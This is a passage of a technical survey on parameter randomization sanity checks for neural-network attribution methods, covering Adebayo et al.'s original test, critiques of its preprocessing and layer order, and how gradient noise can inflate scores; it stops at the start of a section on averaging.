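# Refined parameter randomization tests for attribution methods: bottom-up, smooth and efficient variants

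## The original parameter randomization test and its verdicts

A parameter randomization test checks whether an attribution map, a kind of explanation of a neural network, depends on what the network has learned. An image classifier passes pixel values through a stack of layers to compute a score for each class it can recognise. An attribution method assigns each pixel a number for its contribution to one of those scores. These numbers, displayed as an image, form the attribution map, also called a saliency map. A doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis. Nobody has a correct map for comparison, so researchers test maps indirectly. In a randomization test, they replace the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, with random ones and compute the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on the weights.

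*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) gave the test its standard form, and the test's results shaped opinion about which attribution methods to trust. Later researchers found faults in the procedure and proposed three changes: randomizing layers starting from the input, averaging maps over noisy copies of the input, and measuring how much more complex a map becomes instead of how similar it stays to the original.

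### The methods under test

Ten attribution methods recur in this literature. Most start from the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as one pixel changes and the others stay fixed. The method called Gradient reports these rates with their signs. Saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drops the sign and keeps the largest value across a pixel's colour channels. They reasoned from linear models, in which the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel; close to any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model with the gradient as its weights. Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps.

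Other methods multiply the gradient by the input. Input×Gradient does just that, pixel by pixel. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, needs a baseline image x′, usually a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image x and multiplies the average by the pixel's distance from the baseline:

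IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. Instead of using the full line, GradientSHAP randomly samples baselines and points between them and the image, then averages the gradient times the difference between image and baseline over the samples. The result approximates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for splitting a payoff among players.

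Grad-CAM produces coarser attribution maps. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes it, the method takes the gradients that flow into the last convolutional layer and averages them over each feature map of that layer to get that feature map's weight. The attribution map is the positive part of the weighted sum of the feature maps.

The last three methods change the rules for passing signals backward through the network. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU, a unit that replaces negative inputs with zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score itself backward, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. LRP-ε counts both positive and negative contributions and adds a tiny constant ε to keep the division stable. LRP-z+ counts only positive contributions. Adebayo and colleagues adopt an earlier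 result that LRP-ε is equivalent to Input×Gradient for ReLU networks without bias terms.

### What the test does

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the reasoning behind the test with a two-input model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every input. Suppose training produced the weights (3, −1) and randomization replaced them with (−0.5, 2). The Gradient map changes from the first pair to the second, as it should, since the two models compute different things. An edge detector's output depends only on the input, so it would be the same for both models and couldn't be used to tell them apart.

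Input×Gradient is a less clear case, even in this example. For the input (10, 0.1), its map goes from (30, −0.1) to (−5, 0.2). Both signs flip, but the first feature's attribution is still much larger in magnitude than the second's, because the first input value is much larger. Whether the map "changed" depends on whether one compares signs or relative magnitudes, and much of the later dispute is about what to compare.

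The experimenter first computes the attribution map of an image with a trained deep network. They then replace the output layer's weights with random draws, recompute the map for the same image and class, and measure how similar it is to the original. In the cascading version of the test, they repeat this from the top down, randomizing one more layer each time, until no trained weights remain (full randomization). In a second version, they randomize one layer at a time and keep the trained weights in all the others, which isolates each layer's influence on the map.

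Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and randomized it in 17 blocks. They also tested a small convolutional network and a plain multi-layer network, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave qualitatively similar results.

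They compared maps using Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. They computed it once on signed scores and once on absolute values. On ImageNet they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a correlation of local edge directions. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. Every score was within 0.002 of zero, so a high score does indicate a real resemblance.

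### Passes, failures and mixed results

Guided Backpropagation failed the test. Its maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. Adebayo and colleagues also tested an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained network and from one with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Worryingly, both looked plausible, because they resembled the output of an edge detector and a person who expects a classifier to look at outlines will find such maps convincing.

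Gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The evidence for Grad-CAM was mixed, though. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were at the top of the range, along with those of the two methods that failed, so its pass depends on the other comparisons.

The results for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient depended on the similarity measure. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks were randomized, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input, which imprints the image on the map regardless of the gradient.

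In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) later measured that effect by running Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier. On an Inception network, removing the multiplier almost halved SSIM, and the maps began to look random from the third randomized layer on. On a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, both variants changed under randomization. They had summed the scores over each word's many internal dimensions, so positive and negative values largely cancelled. The split verdict therefore reflects the use of images more than Integrated Gradients itself. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies a randomization test to Earth-system models, adds a sensible control for the problem by correlating the trained and randomized maps with the input as well as with each other. Input×Gradient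 does well there.

Adebayo and colleagues mainly warned that a method that fails the test cannot help with tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging it, and that the look of a map is a poor guide to whether its method passes. In a companion test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed. They described their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", but many readers treated it as a verdict. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, read the 2018 paper as recommending gradient-based methods over those with modified backward rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of local additive methods, calls the checks necessary but insufficient and still lists the failure of Guided Backpropagation as their best-known finding. This does not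 settle whether the finding holds up under the revised tests.

Hedström and colleagues group the objections to the original test into three kinds. First, preprocessing the maps by taking absolute values and rescaling them can create or hide similarity. Second, randomizing from the output down leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test, and much of what they pass forward survives. Third, maps of unrelated noise get the best scores on the similarity measures, so the test overrates noisy methods.

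### Repairing the preprocessing: signs

The objection about signs is older than the main paper. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which presented a workshop version of the test, reported that explanations, including those from Integrated Gradients, look much the same for networks with random weights as for trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, where they traced the Integrated Gradients result on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

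One was taking the absolute value of the scores. A positive score marks a pixel that raised the class score and a negative one a pixel that lowered it, and completeness holds only for the signed scores. The maps (4, −3, 1) and (−4, 3, −1) assign opposite effects to every pixel, yet their absolute values are identical. Sundararajan and Taly saw such sign changes within single digits, where parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative as randomization progressed. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation dropped to 0.0.

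The other choice was to count pixels whose score is zero by construction. Integrated Gradients gives zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is as black as the baseline. Those pixels score zero in both maps, whichever two networks are compared. When pixels are ranked by absolute value, these zeros all tie for last place, which raises the rank correlation. Two random positive vectors correlate above 0.8 if the same half of their entries is set to zero. When pixels are ranked by signed score, the zeros fall in the middle of the order and have little effect on the correlation.

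When Sundararajan and Taly kept the absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation fell sharply at the first randomized layer and then levelled off near 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to the shared image. With random gradients, an Integrated Gradients map is in effect the image times a random vector, and two such products correlate at 0.424 on average. Their evidence covers one method on one simple dataset, and they said that it does not make Integrated Gradients trustworthy. It does show that the workshop paper had not shown that the method was untrustworthy. In response, the main paper reported signed and unsigned correlations side by side, which revealed the split result.

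There is a good reason to drop signs in some cases. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, though both are balls, and on ImageNet they got clearer pictures from absolute values. So the choice has to depend on the method. Hedström and colleagues take absolute values for Saliency and SmoothGrad, keep only positive values for Grad-CAM, and leave all other methods signed. This is reasonable, but it means that Gradient is compared with signs and SmoothGrad, an average of gradients, without them, so a difference between their results may not come from the smoothing alone.

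There is still no standard practice. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a new attribution framework, omits SSIM from its cascading test because of the later criticism but still reports the rank correlation of absolute values.

### Repairing the preprocessing: scale

Maps from different methods, or from a trained and a random network, can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so SSIM and squared differences make sense only after rescaling. Rank correlation doesn't need rescaling, since multiplying a whole map by a positive number doesn't change the order of its values. The original test divided each map by its largest absolute value, which scaled it to the range from −1 to 1. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object that the maximum is too unstable for this purpose. It depends on a single pixel, and for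 normally distributed scores it tends to grow with the number of pixels. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. The problem is worse for gradient maps, which contain a few pixels with values far above the rest. Smilkov and colleagues had to cap these outliers at the 99th percentile to keep their pictures from being almost entirely black.

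The replacement divides every score by the square root of the mean squared score, taken over a map of height H and width W:

normalized a(h, w) = a(h, w) / √( (1/HW) Σ a(h′, w′)² )

Suppose a map has four pixels with scores (1, −1, 3, 5). The squares sum to 36, so their mean is 9 and the root of that mean is 3. Dividing each score by 3 gives the normalized map (0.33, −0.33, 1, 1.67). A second map of (0.01, −0.01, 0.03, 0.05) normalizes to the same values, as it should, since the two maps differ only in scale.

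The gain in stability is visible in a larger map, where 9,999 pixels score 1 or −1 and one pixel scores 5. If randomization only raises that one pixel to 10, dividing by the maximum halves the magnitude of all the other pixels, from 0.2 to 0.1. Under the new rule, their magnitude drops only from 0.999 to 0.995.

Binder and colleagues rejected the ordinary standard deviation because it measures distance from the map's mean, which has no particular meaning in these methods. Their rule instead sets the average squared distance from zero, the score of a pixel that contributed nothing, to 1 and leaves the signs unchanged. Hedström and colleagues, who use the rule for their SSIM comparisons, note that it is a poor choice for display because it sets no upper or lower limit on the scores.

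Sundararajan and Taly observed that the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores shrinks towards zero as randomization proceeds, because the network's score for the original class collapses. This shrinkage is a real response to the loss of the weights, but either rule erases it, as does any rescaling of the map.

Binder and colleagues repeated the top-down test on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, using a better normalization of their own. Guided Backpropagation still did worse than Gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

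## Randomizing layers from the input end first

Guided Backpropagation still ranked behind the gradient methods after the better normalization, so Binder and colleagues examined the randomization itself. The original test starts at the output layer and works down, so some layers near the input keep their trained weights until the last step and respond to the same edges and textures as before. Binder and colleagues gave three arguments that the map of such a partly randomized network should resemble the original map, and suggested starting from the input end instead.

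They split the network at the boundary between trained and random layers:

f(x, θ_R) = g(φ(x), θ_R)

The lower part, φ, keeps its trained weights and turns the image x into features. The upper part, g, uses the random weights θ_R to combine those features into class scores. As the top-down test proceeds, layers move from φ to g until φ has none left.

### Pixels without influence

If φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the class score, whatever g is. Suppose an input has three features and φ(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). If the trained g multiplies these two values by 2 and −1, the class score is x₁ + 3x₂. With random weights of 0.5 and 3, it becomes 3.5x₁ − 2.5x₂. The gradient map changes from (1, 3, 0) to (3.5, −2.5, 0). The third feature correctly scores zero both times, because neither network's output depends on it. A method that wrongly gave it a new score after randomization would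 do better in the test.

Binder and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients, LRP and Shapley values all give little or no score to features without influence. They conclude that top-down randomization can change a faithful map only by a limited amount, and that a method's maps can change more than this only if the method is less faithful, for instance because it is noisy.

They illustrated the point with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They kept the layers up to the twelfth, drew random weights for the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps for three photographs. The outline of a fish, the contours of fingers, a flagstick and a golf ball stayed visible, while a lake, skin and grass stayed irrelevant. They then attributed the summed activations of layer 12 directly to the pixels, which leaves out the later layers, and the uniform surfaces were already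 irrelevant.

The argument is exact only when φ does not respond to a pixel at all, and few pixels in a photograph meet that condition. A random g could in principle amplify a weak response. It mostly doesn't, but this has been observed only on a handful of images and with one attribution method.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes the same effect in a different method's maps. During top-down randomization of a VGG-16, the map for a sea lion lost the animal's shape first and the edges later, because the layers that detect edges kept their weights until late in the sequence. The paper counts this gradual loss as evidence that the method depends on weights at several depths, but the order of the loss follows from the order of the randomization.

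### Skip connections

Many modern networks, such as ResNets, have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The signal can therefore bypass the block's weights. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. They also used LRP to separate the part of the map that passes through the skip connection from the part that passes through the weights. Randomizing a layer in the last block changed the part through the weights a great deal but hardly changed the part through the skip connection. Because the skip part was larger, the whole map barely changed.

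To generalize this beyond LRP, they approximated the layers above the skip connection as linear. The class score then splits into a part that depends on the random weights and a part that does not:

f̂(x; θ_R) = A(x; θ_R) + B(x)

If the attribution method is also linear, its map is the sum of the maps of A and B, and the map of B stays the same whatever the random weights are. A method could show a larger change only by leaving B out or by adding noise.

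*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) provides independent evidence that such blocks tolerate random weights. Zhang, Bengio and Singer replaced the weights of one layer or block at a time in trained networks and measured the loss of accuracy. Many ResNet blocks kept working with freshly drawn weights, and they suggest this may be because the skip connection dominates. In a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, resetting a single block to the values it had before training raised the error rate only from 31.7% to 32.4% on average. Smaller networks were more sensitive. In a ResNet-18, many blocks that had tolerated replaced weights on an easier dataset no longer did on ImageNet.

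However, in the ResNet-34 experiment, Binder and colleagues randomized one layer and left the classifier above it trained, as in the single-layer version of the 2018 test. The cascading, top-down version randomizes the output layer first, and Zhang and colleagues found that a network does not keep its accuracy when its final layer gets new random weights. From then on, B(x) also passes through a random classifier. Skip connections still help trained features reach the output, but they no longer keep the predictions intact. The argument is therefore strong against the single-layer test but weaker against the cascading one.

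### Strong activations usually dominate

Binder and colleagues' remaining argument applies to any ReLU network. Each unit passes a number, its activation, to the next layer, where each unit multiplies the activations it receives by its weights and adds up the products. If some activations are much larger than the rest, random weights can be larger for the smaller activations, but rarely by enough to make up for the difference.

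Their Theorem 2 gives a bound on how often this happens. Let X_L be a set of large activations and X_S a set of small ones, none of them negative, with every member of X_L at least K times as large as every member of X_S. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Provided that the weighted sum of the large activations is positive, the weighted sum of the small ones equals or exceeds it with a probability of at most

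P = 1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π, where γ = √(|X_S| / |X_L|)

and |X_S| and |X_L| are the numbers of activations in the two sets.

The proof uses the fact that a sum with normal, zero-mean weights is itself normal with mean zero. The standard deviation of the sum is proportional to the square root of the summed squares of the activations. The ratio of two such sums follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, whose width equals the ratio of the two standard deviations. Under the theorem's conditions, this width is at most γ/K, and P is the share of the area under the curve to the right of 1.

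If ten activations equal 10, ten equal 1, and the weights are standard normal, the weighted sum of the large activations has a standard deviation of √1000, or about 31.6, and that of the small ones has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. Here K is 10 and γ is 1, which gives P ≈ 3%. With ninety small activations instead of ten, γ rises to 3 and P to about 9%, so having more small activations can partly compensate for their size. Both probabilities double if signs are ignored and only the sums' magnitudes are compared.

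Binder and colleagues also give a version for average contributions, which is relevant for comparing how bright two regions of a map look. This version inverts γ, and the probability for the ninety small activations drops to about 1%.

They estimated the probabilities for trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 networks from their activations on 1,000 ImageNet images. In each layer they compared the top 5, 10 or 15% of activations with the bottom 10 to 50%. The probabilities were low, largely because ReLU units produce many zeros. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations are zero. Without such gaps the bound would be of little use. For the bottom half against the top 5%, γ is about 3.2, and K would have to reach 20 before P fell to 5%.

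The theorem concerns a single unit, whereas a map depends on many layers of units. Binder and colleagues point to the VGG-16 maps as a sign that whole networks behave the same way. To link activations to attribution scores, they use a property shared by Input×Gradient, Shapley values and a form of LRP. With these methods, if two activations feed only the same unit and both contribute positively, the one with the larger contribution gets a score at least as large in magnitude.

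Gradient lacks this property. Its score for an activation depends on the weight, not on the activation's size, so the theorem gives much less reason to expect a Gradient map to survive randomization. Part of Gradient's lead over LRP in the top-down test may come from this difference, which is unrelated to how faithfully either method describes the trained network.

### The bottom-up procedure

In bottom-up order, the experimenter runs the same cascade from the layer nearest the input to the output layer. After the first step, the trained layers above receive features unlike any that occurred in training. In the formula, φ is now random and g is trained, so the strongly active trained features central to Theorem 2 are absent from the start.

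Binder and colleagues suggested randomizing layers from the input end first. They wrote that this might partly address the problem of large activations, but they did not test it.

Methods that multiply by the input leave traces of the image in their maps, which contributes to the similarity between maps before and after randomization in either order. The reasoning behind Theorem 2 also applies to pixel values, since large ones usually outweigh small ones in a random first layer.

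Binder and colleagues proposed two other refinements. The first is to measure change only in the pixels to which the model responds, by attributing the activations of an intermediate layer to the input and discarding every pixel with a score of zero. The second is to identify the part of the network's function that randomization leaves unchanged, such as whatever passes through the skip connections, and to check only whether the attribution map for the rest of the function has changed.

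Both require decisions about the particular architecture, such as which layer to attribute from and which paths count as unchanged. The original test runs on any network with weights, and Binder and colleagues concede that their refinements would lose this universality. In the preprint, they also call the refinements hard to characterize formally. The pixel filter also needs a trustworthy attribution method to decide which pixels count, but researchers run the test because they don't know which methods are trustworthy.

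Bottom-up order needs no such decisions. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists it in a catalogue of explanation metrics as a common variant, along with top-down, single-layer and full randomization. The catalogue also describes an approach for gradient-based methods that leaves the weights unchanged and inserts a random activation vector at a chosen layer. This breaks the causal connection between the layers below and the output.

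### The two orders compared on ImageNet

Hedström and colleagues ran the missing comparison, randomizing VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in both orders and measuring similarity with SSIM. Each network's classification accuracy fell to about 0.001, the chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as they randomized a single layer at either end.

The attribution maps changed more slowly, and for them the order of randomization mattered. SSIM tended to drop faster in bottom-up order, and every attribution method scored better. The maps from LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in top-down order, now changed noticeably. The gaps between methods shrank.

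However, the rankings barely changed. Hedström and colleagues ranked the methods by the area under each SSIM curve, so a method whose maps change early gets a small area and a high rank. They suspect that other factors, such as SSIM's sensitivity to noise, still affect the ranking. In their main text, they cite the same experiment as evidence that the order of randomization influences how the test ranks methods, a stronger claim than the results support.

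Binder and colleagues argued that maps stay similar partly because randomization leaves the model's prediction behaviour partly unchanged. The accuracy figures complicate this explanation, since judged by accuracy, the model makes no useful predictions after the first step of top-down randomization. The trained features, however, keep their positions in the image. A random combination of those features is still a function of them, so a faithful map of it will still mark where they occur. This is enough to account for high similarity scores in the top-down test, even if the predictions don't survive.

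To find out why the bottom-up scores are better, Hedström and colleagues used LRP-ε to explain the output of an intermediate layer as well as the output of the whole network. They sorted the original scores into 100 bins by size, randomized either the first or the last layer that has weights, and recorded the average change in each bin. Randomizing the first layer changed both explanations, while randomizing the last layer changed only the explanation of the final output, and by less.

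The last layer plays no part in computing an intermediate layer's output, so randomizing it could not have changed an explanation of that output. Randomizing the first layer also changed the explanation of the final output more than randomizing the last layer did, which was not certain in advance. Hedström and colleagues infer that bottom-up order disrupts the model's reasoning more and comes closer to fully randomizing the output, which they consider a requirement for a sound test. The greater disruption is plausible, but their accuracy curves do not support the claim about the output, since accuracy reaches chance at the same step in both orders.

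### Whether a faster fall means a better test

Both orders end with a network in which every weight is random, so the final similarity score cannot depend on the order, apart from chance differences in the random weights. The order affects only the intermediate scores and any measure that averages scores across the stages, such as the area under the curve.

The order in which layers are randomized can greatly change a method's average similarity score. In a 16-layer network, a method whose map depends only on the weights of the layer nearest the input would score 1 while that layer is intact and 0 once it is randomized. In top-down order, it would score 1 for fifteen steps and 0 at the last, for an average of 0.94. In bottom-up order, it would score 0 at every step, which is a perfect result. For a method that depends only on the output layer, the two averages would be reversed. Each method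 would get a perfect result in one of the orders, although neither describes the network as a whole.

An edge map drawn with a network's own first-layer filters would come close to the first of these cases. It would pass the bottom-up test as soon as the first layer was randomized, but it would not help explain why the network preferred one class to another. Similarly, Guided Backpropagation's edge-like maps may change faster in bottom-up order mainly because the trained edge filters are lost. Hedström and colleagues' results do not rule this out.

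Top-down order can expose a method's insensitivity to the final layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the top-down test to a variant of LRP called SplitLRP, while acknowledging the criticism of that order. The maps stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of about 1.00, and the paper explains that changes to the final layer's weights have little effect on these maps. A bottom-up test might have made SplitLRP look better, but the insensitivity would still matter because the final layer turns features into scores for particular classes.

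Bottom-up order may also do more damage to the network. When Zhang and colleagues reset single layers of VGG networks to their values from before training, the networks were sensitive to changes in the bottom layers and robust to changes in the top ones. These experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and restored the old starting values instead of drawing fresh random ones. Fresh values do more harm. In a small fully connected network, they reduced accuracy to chance whichever layer Zhang and colleagues randomized. Still, if the bottom layers matter most, maps should change faster in bottom-up order whether or not the attribution methods are good.

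A harsh disturbance is enough to test whether a map depends on the weights at all. It helps in comparing methods only if the gaps it closes between them were artefacts. Binder and colleagues give reasons to think that some of the gaps under top-down randomization were artefacts, since a faithful map should keep some of its structure while φ is intact. But a large enough disturbance will also hide real differences, because it changes nearly every map. Separating the two effects would require attribution methods whose dependence on each layer is known beforehand, like the imaginary ones above. Hedström and colleagues write that bottom-up randomization still needs empirical validation.

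Their comparison also uses only SSIM, and how quickly similarity falls depends on the measure, as Adebayo and colleagues' results for Integrated Gradients showed. In those results, signed rank correlation fell so quickly in top-down order that it could hardly have fallen faster in bottom-up order.

### A case with scores for both orders

In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, Meijer and Bos (2025) published scores for randomizing layers in both orders and for randomizing single layers. Their method explains why a network places two items close together or far apart. It hides random parts of one image, measures the distance from each masked version to the other item, and builds a map from the masks that gave the largest and smallest distances. For the randomization test, they explained the distance between a photograph of a bee and one of a fly in VGG-16, and compared the maps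 by rank correlation.

For the two cascades, the step number in the table is the number of layers with random weights. In the last column, it identifies the one layer that Meijer and Bos randomized while the other fifteen kept their trained weights.

| Step | Bottom-up | Top-down | Single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
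| 8 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.02 | −0.19 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| Mean of all 16 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.44 |

At the first step, the map changed more in top-down order than in bottom-up order, the opposite of the pattern in Hedström and colleagues' SSIM curves. At the second step, it changed more in bottom-up order. Neither difference means much, because the two scores are 0.24 apart even at the last step, where all 16 layers are random in both cascades and the scores should agree.

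Chance can easily produce a gap of that size. The masks divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid, so each map contains roughly 64 independent values. The correlation between two unrelated maps then has a standard deviation of about 0.13. With one pair of images and one random draw per step, the table cannot show that either order is faster.

The single-layer scores are more informative. Many are above 0.5 and one reaches 0.92, so randomizing the weights in one layer often leaves much of the map in place. Meijer and Bos do not state which end they numbered the layers from in this column, but the scores are low at both ends, from 0.10 to 0.11 in the first three rows and 0.18 in the last. Each cascade therefore starts with a layer that strongly affects the map, and randomizing more layers can't lower the correlation much further. Meijer and Bos preferred to judge the maps by eye, and they saw the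 structure disappear after the first layer in both orders.

The effect of randomization order may also depend on the type of method. Distance Explainer uses only the network's outputs, and one random layer at either end is enough to make those useless for classification. LRP and Guided Backpropagation send signals back through the layers, which lets trained lower layers directly shape the map. If this explanation is right, the order matters mainly for methods that send signals through the layers, and Hedström and colleagues' finding may not apply to methods that treat the network as a black box.

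### Scoring only the end state

An experimenter can avoid choosing a layer order by comparing only the trained network and the fully randomized one. Hedström and colleagues describe this as potentially more straightforward than any layer-by-layer procedure. They use it in their efficient test, while their smooth test randomizes layers from the bottom up. *Playing the network backward* also reports similarity only at full randomization, averaged over 565 images.

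This loses the information about which layers a map depends on, and it takes the network as far as possible from one a user would want explained. *Playing the network backward* found an extreme case with LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide patches of the image and observe the effect on the output. In a fully random ResNet-50, the output no longer depended on the patches, and both methods produced a constant map. The paper assigns such maps a similarity of 0 by convention, so both methods score as if they had passed the test.

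## Averaging over noisy inputs: the smooth test

Constant maps and maps of random numbers can both earn a good similarity score while explaining nothing. Random numbers have nothing to do with the weights, but two sets of them rarely look alike, so a method that produced only random numbers would appear to respond to every randomized layer. Gradient maps of deep networks contain something close to noise, and Binder and colleagues argued that it improves the maps' scores in the original test. Hedström and colleagues designed the smooth test to average this noise away before comparing the maps.

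### Where the noise comes from

A ReLU unit is on when it passes its input along and off when it outputs zero. The gradient for an image is a sum over the paths through the network on which every unit is on, and each path adds the product of its weights. A slight change to the image switches some units on and others off, which changes the set of paths. In a deep network, this can change the gradient considerably.

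Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, named this tendency gradient shattering and studied how it grows with depth. They first used networks with random weights, a single number as input and 200 units in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk, but with 24 layers it jumped without visible pattern, like white noise. The gradient of a 50-layer network with skip connections behaved in a way that fell between the two.

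For networks without skip connections, they proved that the gradients at two typical inputs have a correlation of 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers up to the output. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. It halves with each layer because a typical input turns on half the units in a layer, while two typical inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Each further layer therefore halves the share of paths open to one input but quarters the share open to both.

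Skip connections greatly slow the decline. In networks that also use batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, the correlation falls roughly in proportion to 1/√L. For a 100-layer network, the theory gives a correlation of 0.7 if the network multiplies each block's output by 0.1 before adding it to the block's input, and 0.1 if it adds the output unscaled.

The theorems apply to networks with fresh random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The theorems therefore describe the end of a randomization test better than its start. They also concern pairs of inputs for which only a quarter of the network's units are active on both, whereas two nearly identical images share many more active units.

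Smilkov and colleagues provide the evidence for trained networks and nearly identical images. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with added noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the three colour values of a single pixel changed sharply, even relative to the largest value in the gradient.

A gradient map can be treated as the sum of a signal, which stays much the same for all images close to the one under study, and noise, which varies between those images. Repeating the calculation with the same image and weights gives the same map, so the noise is not random in the ordinary sense. But a network with new weights has largely unrelated noise, so the noise in its map will not match the noise in the original map, even where the signals agree.

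### Why noise scores well

SSIM is an average over the patches of two maps A and B. For each patch, the score is the product of two fractions:

SSIM(A, B) = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

μ_A and μ_B are the mean scores in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and σ_AB is the covariance, which is positive if the two patches tend to be high and low in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of the scores. The first fraction compares overall brightness, the second compares patterns, and identical patches score 1.

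Binder and colleagues' Theorem 1 takes the means as fixed and assumes that the covariance is not negative. Under these conditions, the expected absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and that minimum is at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The covariance appears only in the numerator of the second fraction, so the product is smallest when the covariance is as small as the assumption allows. The first fraction cannot exceed 1 in magnitude, because 2|μ_A μ_B| is at most μ_A² + μ_B².

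Suppose two patches have equal means, each has a variance of 1, and C₂ is 0.01. A covariance of 0.6 gives an SSIM of about 0.60. A covariance of zero gives 0.005, which is close to a perfect result in a randomization test. Independent noise has an expected covariance of zero with any map, so it gets this result even though it doesn't depend on the weights.

Binder and colleagues point out that we therefore cannot tell from a low score how much of the change in a map comes from randomization and how much comes from noise.

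Relaxing either of the theorem's conditions does little to avoid the problem. If covariances can be negative, some maps can score below zero, but noise still scores very close to zero. Rescaling the maps does not help either, because a covariance of zero stays zero when a map is divided by a constant.

Other measures share the flaw. Spearman rank correlation is zero on average for unrelated maps. Binder and colleagues also examined the mean squared difference between two maps that they had rescaled with their own normalization. For this measure, larger values count as better results. Each rescaled map has a mean square of 1, so the error equals 2 minus twice the mean product of the two maps. If the scores in each map average to zero, this becomes

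error = 2 × (1 − correlation)

The error is 0 for identical maps and 2 for unrelated ones. In the top-down test, Gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2, which Binder and colleagues considered a possible sign of strong shattering noise. A noise-free map that had changed completely would also reach 2, so the error alone is not proof of noise. But in the top-down test, the lower layers that are still trained should preserve some of a map's structure, so a complete change is harder to explain without noise.

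Binder and colleagues concluded that similarity scores can support a yes-or-no judgement about whether randomization affects a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Even the yes-or-no judgement needs a control, because a method that returned new random numbers each time would pass. The experimenter can detect such a method by computing its map twice with the same weights and checking whether the two maps differ.

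Researchers still often treat low similarity as a favorable result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes an image classifier with patch-level explanations, applies the top-down test with rank correlation and Pearson correlation. It interprets the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But noise in the maps could also lower both correlations. Noise may also have lowered the rank correlations that Meijer and Bos reported, since they built their maps from 1,000 random masks, which can add sampling noise unrelated to gradients.

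### What averaging can recover

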